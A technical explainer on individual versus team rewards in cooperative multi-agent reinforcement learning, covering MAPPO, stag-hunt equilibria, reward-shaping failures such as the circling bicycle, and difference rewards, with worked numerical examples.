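# Individual rewards in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: when they speed learning and when they mislead the team

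## Team rewards, individual rewards and how agents learn from them

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents, such as robots, vehicles or players in a simulated game, to carry out one task together. Each agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. A simulated football team, for example, might earn a reward only when it scores. Early in training the players move more or less at random, but to score they must coordinate a long series of actions to win the ball, get it past the defence and beat the goalkeeper. Whole matches can pass without a goal, leaving the players with no reward to learn from.

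*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) presents a football simulator that offers two rewards. One gives a team +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. This reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero at almost every step. The other adds 0.1 the first time the team has the ball in each of ten regions progressively closer to the opponent's goal, so a team can earn as much by advancing the ball as it would for a goal. A dense reward is one that arrives at most steps, such as a small penalty for every metre between a player and the ball.

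Both of the simulator's rewards go to the team. All agents share the team reward, which defines the task. A designer, or a program, can also give a single agent an extra, individual reward. In *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) suggest rewarding a player for a successful pass, a nice shot or a good tackle, and penalizing a player for straying offside or running off the field. An individual reward is a proxy. For example, a designer may reward passes because they expect a team that passes well to score more.

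Team and individual rewards can favor different behavior even in very simple tasks. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes two agents gathering scattered resources under time pressure. If both receive a reward whenever either one collects something, the best plan is to divide the area and finish quickly. If each is rewarded only for what it collects itself, an agent can do better by first taking the resources nearest its partner, even though the task then takes longer.

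### The formal model

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, with $N$ agents. At step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$, which is a complete description of the situation. In football, the state includes the ball, every player's position and fatigue, and the score. Agent $i$ receives an observation $o^i_t$, which may omit much of the state, and chooses an action $a^i_t$. The agents' actions form the joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$. The state and joint action determine the probability of each possible next state.

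An agent's policy $\pi_i(a^i \mid \tau^i)$ gives the probability of each action, given the agent's history $\tau^i$ of observations and actions. The history matters because a single observation can hide what the agent needs to know, such as where a teammate went after leaving its field of view. The joint policy is the set of all the agents' policies. Since each agent acts on its own history alone, the probability of a joint action is a product:

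$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \boldsymbol{\tau}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(a^i \mid \tau^i).$$

In the usual Dec-POMDP the environment returns one reward per step, common to all. Wang and colleagues replace it with a vector of $N+1$ numbers,

$$\mathbf{r}_t = (r^1_t, \dots, r^N_t, \hat r_t),$$

where $r^i_t$ is agent $i$'s individual reward and $\hat r_t$ is the team reward. Only the last entry counts toward success. The team's objective is its expected return, the discounted sum of team rewards over an episode:

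$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \hat r_t\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.993 in their football experiments, so a goal 100 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one, and a goal 500 steps away for about 3 per cent as much.

A joint policy that completes a hundred passes and never scores has $J = 0$, however much individual reward it collected. Evaluations also leave out individual rewards, and usually the discount too. For example, *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026), a study of automatically written reward programs, measures every policy by its task reward alone, whatever extra reward it trained on. *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (Freed, Kapoor and colleagues, 2021) instead takes the sum of all agents' individual rewards as the objective,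 which suits a delivery fleet where every parcel counts. In the football example, that sum is only a guess about what leads to goals.

Finding the best joint policy exactly is feasible only for tiny problems. Amato (2024) notes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that the worst-case difficulty is essentially doubly exponential, because each agent needs an action for every history it might have, and the number of joint policies is the product of the numbers of policies available to each agent. Practical methods instead improve the policies gradually from sampled play.

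### How a policy learns from reward

Most of the methods in this field are policy-gradient methods. The agents play some episodes, and the algorithm then makes each action more probable if things went better than expected after it and less probable if they went worse. The measure of "better than expected" is the advantage: the expected return after taking this action in this situation, minus the expected return from the situation as such. With $\theta_i$ for the adjustable parameters of agent $i$'s policy, usually the weights of a neural network, the update follows

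$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[A_t \, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a^i_t \mid \tau^i_t)\right].$$

Nobody knows the expected returns in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict them. (The policy network is the actor, hence "actor-critic".) If the critic's prediction for a state is $V(s)$, the one-step estimate of the advantage is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

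Suppose the critic estimates the value of the current position at 0.2 goals and, after a player passes, the value of the new position at 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the pass has an estimated advantage of $0.495 - 0.2 = 0.295$, even though no one has scored. A good critic therefore turns a sparse reward into feedback at every step. But until the team has scored some goals by chance, every return in the data is zero, so the critic learns to predict zero everywhere and the advantages carry no information. Individual rewards are meant to provide feedback during this early period.

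Even after the team starts scoring, the advantage under a shared reward is a noisy measure of any one player's contribution. If a defender does something foolish just before a teammate scores, the foolish action is reinforced. These errors average out over many episodes, but Freed and colleagues argue that the noise grows with the size of the team, because each agent's update includes the effects of every other agent's actions. Working out whose actions deserve the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

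Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the algorithm can observe everything, and centralised training with decentralised execution makes use of this. During training, the critic may take in the full state or all agents' observations together, but the policies may use only the information each agent will have when it acts. The critic can use the extra information because the designer discards it after training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant approach in cooperative work. However, in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) found drawbacks as well as benefits to a centralised critic, both in theory and in experiments.

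MAPPO, short for multi-agent proximal policy optimisation, is the algorithm of this kind that matters most here. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, showed that it matched or beat more elaborate methods on most of the tasks they tried, and Urgun still used it as the fixed learner in October 2026. Its main idea is to limit how far a policy moves on the strength of one batch of experience. Let

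$$\eta^i_t = \frac{\pi_{\theta_i}(a^i_t \mid \tau^i_t)}{\pi_{\theta_i^{\text{old}}}(a^i_t \mid \tau^i_t)}$$

be the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. MAPPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\eta^i_t A^i_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\eta^i_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A^i_t\right)\right],$$

where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits. Say $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the old policy passed in some situation with probability 0.10. If the pass had a positive advantage, the objective improves as the probability rises to 0.12 and is flat beyond that. If the advantage was negative, there is nothing more to gain below 0.08. When the probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the push to correct the error stays in force.

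Limiting the size of each policy update matters more in a team than for a lone agent, because each agent's teammates are learning too. The advantage estimated from earlier matches depends on how teammates behaved then, and their behavior has since changed. Yu and colleagues suspect that this is why large values of $\epsilon$ often did badly in their tests, and they recommend keeping $\epsilon$ under 0.2.

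In the version of MAPPO that Yu and colleagues tested, all agents share one reward. Other researchers keep the clipped objective but compute agent $i$'s advantage from its own reward, with a separate value estimate for each agent. Urgun and Gungor (2026) do this in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*. Wang and colleagues describe the same approach as the basis for IRAT, their method of training one policy per agent on individual reward and another on team reward. Readers of a paper can easily miss whether a program called MAPPO keeps the agents' rewards separate, but this determines whether some of a designer's choices have any effect.

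### Good and poor equilibria

Under suitable assumptions, policy-gradient methods are guaranteed to reach a local optimum, a point from which small changes bring no improvement. For a team, a local optimum can be a poor outcome. The relevant idea from game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone.

*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) illustrates the problem with the stag hunt, a game in which two agents each choose A or B once. Each cell gives agent 1's reward, then agent 2's.

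| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both agents do best when both play A, and neither has reason to switch to B, since it would then get 3 instead of 4. Both playing B is also an equilibrium. An agent that switches to A alone drops from 2 to 0, so the pair can leave this equilibrium only if both agents switch at once.

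Learning tends to lead to the poor equilibrium. At the start, agent 2 plays A and B about equally often, so agent 1 can expect $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 0 = 2$ from A and $0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2.5$ from B. The policy gradient shifts agent 1 toward B, which makes A even less attractive to agent 2, and this continues until both settle on B. A is the better choice only if the partner plays it more than two thirds of the time.

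Suppose each agent instead receives the total of the two rewards, which is 8 when both play A, 4 when both play B, and 3 when they differ. Against a partner who plays at random, A now yields an average of 5.5 and B 3.5, and A is the better choice whenever the partner plays it more than one time in six. Sharing the reward therefore leads agents that start at random toward both playing A. Both playing B is still an equilibrium, however, because an agent that switches to A alone lowers the total from 4 to 3.

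Even with a common reward, agents may not learn the best joint policy. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses the climbing game as a test. In this game, two agents with three actions each always receive the same reward. The best joint action earns 11, but if one agent deviates from it, the team can receive −30. Another joint action earns 7 and is also an equilibrium. Agents that are still exploring deviate often, so they learn to avoid the joint action that earns 11. With a common reward, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, since no single agent can improve on the best the team can do, but a team at an equilibrium may be far from its best. This distinction will matter for potential-based shaping, which adds a reward computed from changes in a score of the state, because its guarantee for teams concerns equilibria.

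### Three ways to deliver an extra reward

A designer who rewards an intermediate event must also decide which agents receive the reward. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, two cooks fill a pot with ingredients and deliver soup. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and the standard extra reward for putting an ingredient into a pot is 3. If cook 1 puts in an onion, the designer must decide whether those 3 points go to cook 1 alone or to both cooks.

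| Delivery | Cook 1 receives | Cook 2 receives | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the acting agent alone | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Split equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Summed over all agents, paid to each | 3 | 3 | 6 |

All three approaches are in use. The game's built-in extra reward goes to the cook who performs the action. Urgun and Gungor divide the same rewards equally in their hand-designed version. Every player receives the sum of all players' dense rewards in the football experiments of Yu and colleagues. Difference rewards are a more principled way to decide what each agent receives, because they reward an agent for what its presence adds to the team's performance.

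Each agent then trains on the summed reward, which combines the team reward with its individual reward, typically as $\hat r_t + \lambda r^i_t$ for agent $i$, with a weight $\lambda$ that the designer picks. Papers also differ in how much of the team reward each agent receives, which can mislead comparisons between them. Urgun gives each agent the full team reward, so each cook receives 20 for a delivery. Urgun and Gungor divide it among the agents, so each cook receives 10. At $\lambda = 1$, the same 3 points for an onion therefore weigh twice as much relative to a delivery in the second set-up as in the first.

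For a learner that optimises a single team total, paying the acting cook and splitting the payment are the same thing. Such a learner maximises the expected sum of everyone's rewards, and Freed and colleagues write out the gradient for agent $i$ in that case:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a^i_t \mid s_t) \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(Q_j(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) - b_{ij}\right)\right].$$

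Here $Q_j$ is the future reward that agent $j$ can expect after the joint action, and $b_{ij}$ is a baseline that doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action, so it doesn't change the expected update. The rewards affect the update only through the sum over $j$. Moving 1.5 points from cook 1 to cook 2 raises one term and lowers another by the same amount, so both cooks' expected updates stay the same. Refining how the reward is divided among the agents would therefore have no effect on the trained policies.

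With a learner that keeps each agent's reward separate, the way the 1.5 points are divided affects both cooks' advantages. If only the acting agent receives them, a cook who hands over the onion gets nothing when it reaches the pot, and a soup must eventually be served before that cook's policy shifts toward handing over onions. If the points are split equally, that cook's advantage rises as soon as the onion goes in. This holds even when both cooks share one network, as in Urgun and Gungor's experiments, because the update still weights each cook's actions by that cook's own advantage.

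For this kind of learner, the equal split and the full sum differ only in size. Both give the two cooks identical rewards, and doubling $\lambda$ under the split reproduces the full sum exactly. Under both, each agent's reward also includes rewards for events the other agents caused. Wang and colleagues give an example from football. If one player runs off the field and the whole team shares the penalty, the other ten receive a punishment unrelated to their own actions.

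## How an added individual reward speeds learning and how it misleads

Suppose a team earns its reward only when three agents each do the right thing at the same moment. Early in training, each does so with probability 0.05, independently of the others, so all three succeed together with probability $0.05^3 = 0.000125$, or once in 8,000 tries. If a reward for approaching the target raises each agent's probability tenfold, to 0.5, they succeed together once in 8 tries, a thousand times as often.

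When a task needs $n$ agents at once, the team succeeds with probability $p^n$, so raising $p$ helps more when $n$ is larger. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses a test in which simulated rovers must observe points of interest, and a "coupling factor" sets how many must be at a point together. Coordination gets harder as the factor rises.

The approach reward in this example only has to bring the agents to the right place often enough that they sometimes earn the team reward by chance. After that, they can learn from the team reward itself. A crude dense reward can therefore help a great deal even if, like this one, it contains no information about cooperation. *CooT* (2025) tests two methods in Overcooked that train a cook with a varied population of partners. Without dense rewards, both methods' returns fell substantially in most kitchens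 and were moderate only in the simplest one.

### A heavy box and some small items

The same kind of reward can also keep a team from its task. Suppose two agents can spend five steps lifting a heavy box together, for which each receives the full team reward of 10. Each can instead spend those steps collecting small items, for an individual reward of 1 per step, multiplied by a weight $w$. An agent that goes to the box alone earns nothing. Rewards are not discounted. Each cell below gives agent 1's summed reward, then agent 2's.

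| | Agent 2 goes to the box | Agent 2 collects items |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes to the box** | 10, 10 | 0, 5w |
| **Agent 1 collects items** | 5w, 0 | 5w, 5w |

When $w$ exceeds 2, collecting items earns an agent more than 10, so it is the better choice whatever the partner does. Even a flawless learning algorithm would then produce two agents that never touch the box. The individual reward has changed the objective, so the best behavior under the summed reward is no longer the best for the team.

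Now let $w = 1$. Lifting together earns each agent 10 and collecting items earns 5, so lifting is still best under the summed reward. But if an agent's partner goes to the box with probability $q$, going there earns the agent $10q$ on average, which is less than it gets from collecting whenever $q$ is below one half. Suppose both agents start by going to the box with probability 0.3. Each earns 3 on average from going and 5 from collecting, so each shifts toward collecting, which lowers the other's average reward for going to the box. Learning therefore leads them to a Nash equilibrium where both collect, even though lifting together would still earn each of them twice as much.

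The game at $w = 1$ is a stag hunt like the one in the previous section, but here the designer created the trap. With $w = 0$, an agent that goes to the box alone gives up nothing, so even a small chance of meeting the partner there makes the trip worthwhile. With a positive weight, the trip is worthwhile only if the partner turns up with probability greater than $w/2$.

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved a limit on how often policy gradient finds the cooperative outcome of a stag hunt from a random start. In the box example, with $w$ between 1 and 2, if both agents' starting probabilities of going to the box are below $w/2$, both gradients point toward items from then on. When starting probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this happens in a fraction $(w/2)^2$ of cases, so learning can succeed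 in at most $1 - w^2/4$ of them.

At $w = 1.5$ the limit is 44 per cent, but the true figure can be much lower. If each probability moves in proportion to its own gradient, the agents end up lifting only when their two starting probabilities sum to more than $w$. This is true of half of all starting points at $w = 1$ but only one in eight at $w = 1.5$, even though lifting still earns more, 10 against 7.5.

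Experiments on other stag hunts gave similar results. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, ran ordinary policy gradient from a grid of 441 starting points, and it reached cooperation from 27 per cent of them. Tang and colleagues ran PPO, the single-agent algorithm behind MAPPO, on games where the penalty for cooperating alone ranged from 5 to 100. PPO rarely found the cooperative outcome, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

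This kind of trap is called relative overgeneralisation. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) defines it as agents preferring a worse equilibrium because each agent's action there is the better choice when its partners act arbitrarily. It can happen without any individual reward, as in the climbing game.

When a team gets stuck, the individual reward isn't necessarily to blame. If the designer can script a team that does the task, comparing its summed reward with the trained team's can help identify the cause. Suppose the scripted pair lifts the box and the trained pair collects items. If the trained pair earns more, the individual reward has changed the objective. If it earns less, training has failed to find the higher-reward behavior.

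### Remedies for each failure

If the added reward has changed the objective, the designer has to lower its weight or choose a different reward. Better exploration doesn't help, because agents that explore more will only discover sooner that collecting items earns more reward. In the box example, any weight below 2 restores the original objective, but that limit depends on details that are easy to overlook. If the designer splits the team reward so that each agent gets 5 for the box, the limit drops to 1. If the agents have time to collect twenty items instead of five, it drops from 2 to 0.5.

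*CycleRL* (2026) trains a controller for an autonomous bicycle. The controller earns a constant reward for every step in which the bicycle stays up, and further rewards for holding the requested speed and heading. The speed and heading rewards have higher weights because training could otherwise converge on a controller that keeps the bicycle standing still.

*s³* (2026) instead chooses a reward that avoids the problem. It trains teams of language-model agents, and a team succeeds if at least one agent reaches the correct answer. Averaging over agents would reward each one for being right itself, which, according to the paper, would encourage the agents to work separately and then argue toward a consensus. With averaging, a team of four in which one agent finds the answer with the others' help would receive a quarter of the reward for four duplicate solutions. *s³* therefore rewards the team's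 best outcome, minus a penalty for the text generated.

Lowering the weight also helps agents avoid a trap. At $w = 0.5$, lifting is the better choice for an agent whose partner turns up more than a quarter of the time, and the simple gradient rule above leads to lifting from seven-eighths of starting points. A lower weight need not weaken early guidance much. Until the team first succeeds, the data contain only individual rewards, and some learners, including the one Urgun and Gungor use, rescale advantages to a standard size before updating the policy, which largely cancels out the weight.

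Lowering the weight late may achieve little, however, because behaviour learned under the changed objective can persist after that objective is gone. Suppose two agents trained at $w = 3$ go to the box only 2 per cent of the time. If the designer cuts the weight to 0.5, a trip to the box earns 0.2 on average and collecting earns 2.5, so the agents keep collecting. Even at $w = 0$, they would meet at the box only once in 2,500 tries, which leaves them almost nothing to learn from.

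To escape, the agents must explore or learn differently. One way is to make them optimistic about their partners. Suppose $w = 1$ again, and each agent goes to the box 30 per cent of the time. An agent earns 4.4 on average. Lifting the box together earns 5.6 more than that, going alone earns 4.4 less, and collecting earns 0.6 more. Since most trips to the box are made alone, going there earns 1.4 less than the agent's overall average, so ordinary policy gradient makes the agents go less often.

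*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaces negative advantages with zero. Solo trips then no longer count against the box, which averages $0.3 \times 5.6 = 1.68$ compared with 0.6 for items, so the agents move toward lifting. The method beat strong baselines on 13 of 19 tasks, including some in Overcooked, and matched them on the others. Optimism makes most sense when bad outcomes usually come from a partner's absence, because an optimistic agent will overrate gambles when bad outcomes come from chance. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) has agents learn from the best next state they consider possible, and restricts the method to deterministic environments.

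Tang and colleagues explore by training several pairs of agents, each under randomly altered rewards. They then score the resulting policies under the original rewards and continue training the best pair. For two-action stag hunts, they prove that at least one of ten such runs reaches the cooperative outcome with probability above 99 per cent. Shcherbinin and colleagues instead make each agent account for how its behavior affects what its partner learns, which raised the share of successful starts from 27 to 43 per cent. Their evidence from neural networks is much weaker. In Overcooked, the median run ended with a return of zero under every variant they tried.

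None of these methods would produce a team that lifts at $w = 3$ unless the designer also judged the training by the team reward or finished it on that reward, because lifting would still be the worse choice under the summed reward.

### Events that agents can repeat for pay

With only five items to collect, an agent can earn a limited reward from collecting, but many other rewarded events can be repeated indefinitely. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the classic case, in which an agent was trained to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for driving toward the goal but no penalty for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led toward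 the goal.

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give an example in which each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. The designer adds 3 for a step in the right direction, so a step forward nets 2 and a step back nets −1. A round trip forward and back therefore earns 1, and the agent can repeat it forever. Without discounting, a little over a hundred round trips earn more than reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of round trips is worth only about 51, so an agent near the goal should still finish. With a discount factor of 0.999, the series is worth about 501, far more than the goal. A small repeatable reward can therefore outweigh the task by more when the agent has a longer horizon.

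A reward for contact can mislead in the same way. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a soccer robot that received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several such failures to rewards that aren't differences in a potential. Potential-based shaping prevents these failures by penalizing an agent for moving away as well as rewarding it for approaching.

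Some rewarded events don't help the team even the first time they happen. In the version of Overcooked that Urgun and Gungor use, a cook can start cooking before the recipe is complete. The built-in extra reward includes 5 points for picking up a cooked soup, whether or not it matches the order, so a cook can earn points for soup that the team can't sell.

### Noise from everyone else's rewards

A designer may try to keep agents from competing for individual rewards by giving every agent the sum of those rewards, but this makes each agent's reward noisier. In a larger version of the warehouse with eleven agents, each might collect five items about half the time at $w = 1$ and receive everyone's item rewards. An agent's own decision to collect adds 5 to its reward. Its ten teammates add 25 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.9, regardless of that decision.

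The expected update stays the same, but the agent needs more episodes to detect the effect of its own choice. A critic given the full state can subtract the predictable 25, but not the random variation around it. Wang and colleagues list three problems with mixing the two kinds of reward: this interference, the changed objective, and the work of tuning the weights.

With a shared team reward, agents also get credit for what their teammates did, but if the reward is sparse, this happens only at the occasional goal. When every agent receives every individual reward, it happens at most steps, which adds noise to learning. Sharing individual rewards can still be worth the noise when several agents contribute to an event, as when one cook passes the onion that another puts in the pot.

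### Useful, misleading and conflicting rewards

Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of individual reward by how they relate to the team's goal. They test each kind in a small simulated task: Predator-Prey, Spread and Attack. The table applies the same distinction to the heavy box.

| Kind | Definition | Example with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | Pursuing the reward leads toward team success | A reward for getting closer to the box |
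| Misleading | Pursuing the reward leads toward team success at first and then traps the agents | A penalty for distance to the nearest box not yet lifted, when there are two boxes far apart |
| Conflicting | The reward penalises something that team success requires | A reward for getting closer to the box, with a penalty for touching another agent, when the box is too small to lift without touching |

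In the misleading case, the distance penalty draws both agents to the first box. Once they lift it, the nearest remaining box is far away, so the penalty jumps. The agents can avoid this increase by standing next to the first box without lifting it. In the conflicting case, getting close helps until the last step, when the agents can complete the task only by accepting a penalty.

These labels describe the individual reward, but whether it does harm also depends on its weight $w$ and the learner. Suppose the individual reward subtracts 1 for each step of contact, and lifting takes two steps of contact. A successful lift then earns each agent $10 - 2w$ on top of its approach reward, so the conflict changes the best behavior only if $w$ exceeds 5. At lower weights it can still create a trap, because agents that keep bumping into each other before their first successful lift may learn to keep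 apart.

The item reward fits none of the three kinds, because it isn't useful, doesn't lead to the box even at first, and doesn't penalise anything that lifting requires. It harms the team only by taking up time that the agents could have spent on the box.

### What changes when there are teammates

In a team, a badly designed reward for one agent can also keep its teammate from learning, whereas a lone agent, like the circling bicycle, spoils only its own training. Suppose agent 2 receives the item reward at $w = 3$, while agent 1 receives only the team reward. Agent 2 learns to collect items and no longer comes to the box, so agent 1 earns zero whatever it does and has nothing to learn from. Agent 1's reward matches the task exactly, so inspecting agent 1 alone would not reveal why it failed to learn.

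At lower weights, the agent without the item reward can instead influence the agent that has it. If agent 2 receives the item reward at $w = 1$ and agent 1 receives only the team reward, agent 1 gives up nothing by going to the box. It therefore goes there increasingly often, as long as agent 2 sometimes goes too. Once agent 1 goes more than half the time, agent 2 does better by joining it. Under the simple gradient rule, the pair ends up lifting from seven starts in eight, compared with one in two when both agents receive the item reward.

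*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) proves that in two-player stag hunts, making just one agent value its partner's reward as well as its own can improve the chance of reaching the good equilibrium. Changing one agent's reward may therefore help even when a designer can't change them all.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a report on the field's challenges, describes the "lazy agent" problem, in which an agent can be discouraged from exploring once a teammate has a useful policy, because its experiments would disrupt the teammate's performance. A later survey, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), gives an example in which the weaker player learns to avoid taking shots. This is reasonable under a shared reward, since the team is more likely to score when the better player shoots, but the weaker player then gets no practice.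 A small individual reward for shooting could keep it practising, though the team would lose some goals while it learned.

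## Testing whether an individual reward agrees with the team's

The heavy-box calculations compared every combination of the agents' actions, which is impossible for a large team. A check that needs less computation is to hold the teammates' behavior fixed, change what one agent does, and see whether that agent's reward and the team's performance move in the same direction.

Suppose two rovers are observing the same site, worth 10 to the team, and neither is observing a second site worth 4. The team earns a site's value once, however many rovers observe it. One rover can stay or move to the second site.

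| Reward for that rover | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 10 | 14 |
| Equal split of a site's value among the rovers observing it | 5 | 4 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 4 |

The team gains 4 if the rover moves. Only the equal split favors staying, because a rover that leaves loses its 5-point share even though its partner still observes the site. The difference reward is the amount a rover's presence adds to the team's total. While both rovers observe the first site, each earns 0 because the team would lose nothing without one of them. A rover that moves earns 4 because the team would lose 4 without it.

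### Alignment and learnability

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, set two requirements for an agent's reward. Let $z_i$ stand for what agent $i$ does, $z_{-i}$ for what everyone else does, and $G(z_i, z_{-i})$ for the team's performance. An individual reward $g_i$ is aligned, or "factored", if

$$g_i(z_i, z_{-i}) \ge g_i(z_i', z_{-i}) \iff G(z_i, z_{-i}) \ge G(z_i', z_{-i})$$

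for every agent, every pair of alternatives $z_i$ and $z_i'$, and every $z_{-i}$. The equal split fails because 5 is more than 4 but 10 is less than 14.

The second requirement is learnability, which compares the agent's influence on its own reward with its teammates' influence. For small changes in behavior it is approximately

$$\lambda_i(z) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{z_i}\, g_i(z) \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{z_{-i}}\, g_i(z) \rVert}.$$

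The team reward is aligned by definition, since $g_i = G$, but every teammate's behavior affects it. A purely local reward is often unaffected by teammates but misaligned. If each rover earned the full value of whatever site it observed, its teammates would not affect its reward, so the denominator would be zero and learnability infinite. But the rover in the example would earn 10 for staying and 4 for moving, so this reward is even less aligned than the equal split.

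Few practical rewards are aligned everywhere, so Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, measure the degree of alignment. They take a state $z$, generate $M$ alternatives $z'$ that differ only in agent $i$'s part, and count how often the two rewards change in the same direction:

$$F_i(z) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{z'} u\big[(g_i(z) - g_i(z'))\,(G(z) - G(z'))\big],$$

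where $u[x]$ is 1 if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A designer can compute this before any training, using states that agents reach by acting at random. Agogino and Tumer did so for 30 simulated rovers. In some regions of the state space, the local reward agreed with the team reward less often than chance. A difference reward computed only from what a rover could observe agreed much more often, and was more learnable than the full version. In their harder test, where the sites changed every episode, this analysis picked out a good reward about a hundred times faster than training with each candidate.

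### Why large teams learn slowly from the team reward

If we add 100 rovers elsewhere on the map, each of which finds a site worth 10 in half of all episodes, the total value of their finds has a standard deviation of 50. The first rover raises the team reward by 4 when it moves, so it must try each option about 1,250 times before that gain is twice the standard error of its estimate. With 400 other rovers, the standard deviation doubles and the number of trials quadruples. Under the difference reward, the distant rovers' finds appear in both terms and cancel, so one trial of each option is enough as long as the first rover's partner stays put.

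Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid this slowdown if it learns from the team reward alone. In their task, each of $n$ agents has one action worth 1 and another worth 0, and the team reward is the average. A trial can return only $n+1$ different values. After $m$ trials, an algorithm can therefore have seen at most $(n+1)^m$ different sequences of rewards, and can have settled on at most that many joint policies, while the correct one could be any of $2^n$. To come within 0.05 of the best reward whichever actions are correct, it needs at least

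$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n + \ln(1/4)}{\ln(n+1)}$$

trials. For 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, that is about 2,800 days.

If the algorithm can also see each agent's local reward, the number of trials it needs grows only with the logarithm of $n$. This result assumes that each agent directly affects a limited number of neighbors and that exploration covers every local situation often enough. The algorithm uses the local rewards to build a model of the whole system, then looks for the joint policy with the highest total reward. No agent pursues its local reward as a goal, so misalignment doesn't arise. In a separate test on a computer network, Bagnell and Ng let each agent pursue its own local reward. The agents learned faster than with the team reward, but had no guarantee of reaching the best cooperative policy.

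### Why the difference reward is aligned

The difference reward for agent $i$ is

$$D_i(z_i, z_{-i}) = G(z_i, z_{-i}) - G(c_i, z_{-i}),$$

where $c_i$ is a fixed default, such as the agent's absence. Suppose the agent changes from $z_i$ to $z_i'$ while its teammates carry on as before. The second term contains only $c_i$ and $z_{-i}$, neither of which has changed, so it cancels:

$$D_i(z_i', z_{-i}) - D_i(z_i, z_{-i}) = G(z_i', z_{-i}) - G(z_i, z_{-i}).$$

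The agent's reward and the team's performance therefore change by the same amount, which proves that the difference reward is aligned.

Alignment does not require an agent's reward to change by the same amount as the team's, but equal changes matter when outcomes are random. An agent with reward $\sqrt{G}$ would always rank two certain outcomes as the team does. But given a choice between a certain $G$ of 9 and an even chance of 0 or 25, it would choose the certain 9, because its expected reward would be $\sqrt 9 = 3$ rather than 2.5. The team would do better on average with the gamble, which has an expected $G$ of 12.5. The difference reward avoids this conflict because it subtracts the same expected amount whichever option the agent chooses.

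The proof works for any subtracted term that doesn't depend on the agent's own behavior, so a designer can choose the one that removes the most noise. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer show that, under certain approximations, the best choice is the team's expected performance over the agent's possible actions. They call the resulting reward the Aristocrat Utility. A rover equally likely to stay or move would have 12 subtracted from its team reward, leaving −2 for staying and 2 for moving, which preserves the gap of 4 between them.

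Wolpert and Tumer tested these rewards on a crowding problem. In one version, 60 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with $x$ visitors is worth $x e^{-x/3}$ to the team, which is highest when $x = 3$. The team does best when three agents attend on each of six nights and the other 42 all attend on the seventh, for a total of about 6.6. If visitors split each night's value equally, agents in the crowd would gain by moving to quieter nights until every night had eight or nine visitors, and the total would fall to about 3.5. Under the difference reward, an agent in the crowd receives almost zero and would receive −0.05 as the fourth visitor on a quieter night, so it stays.

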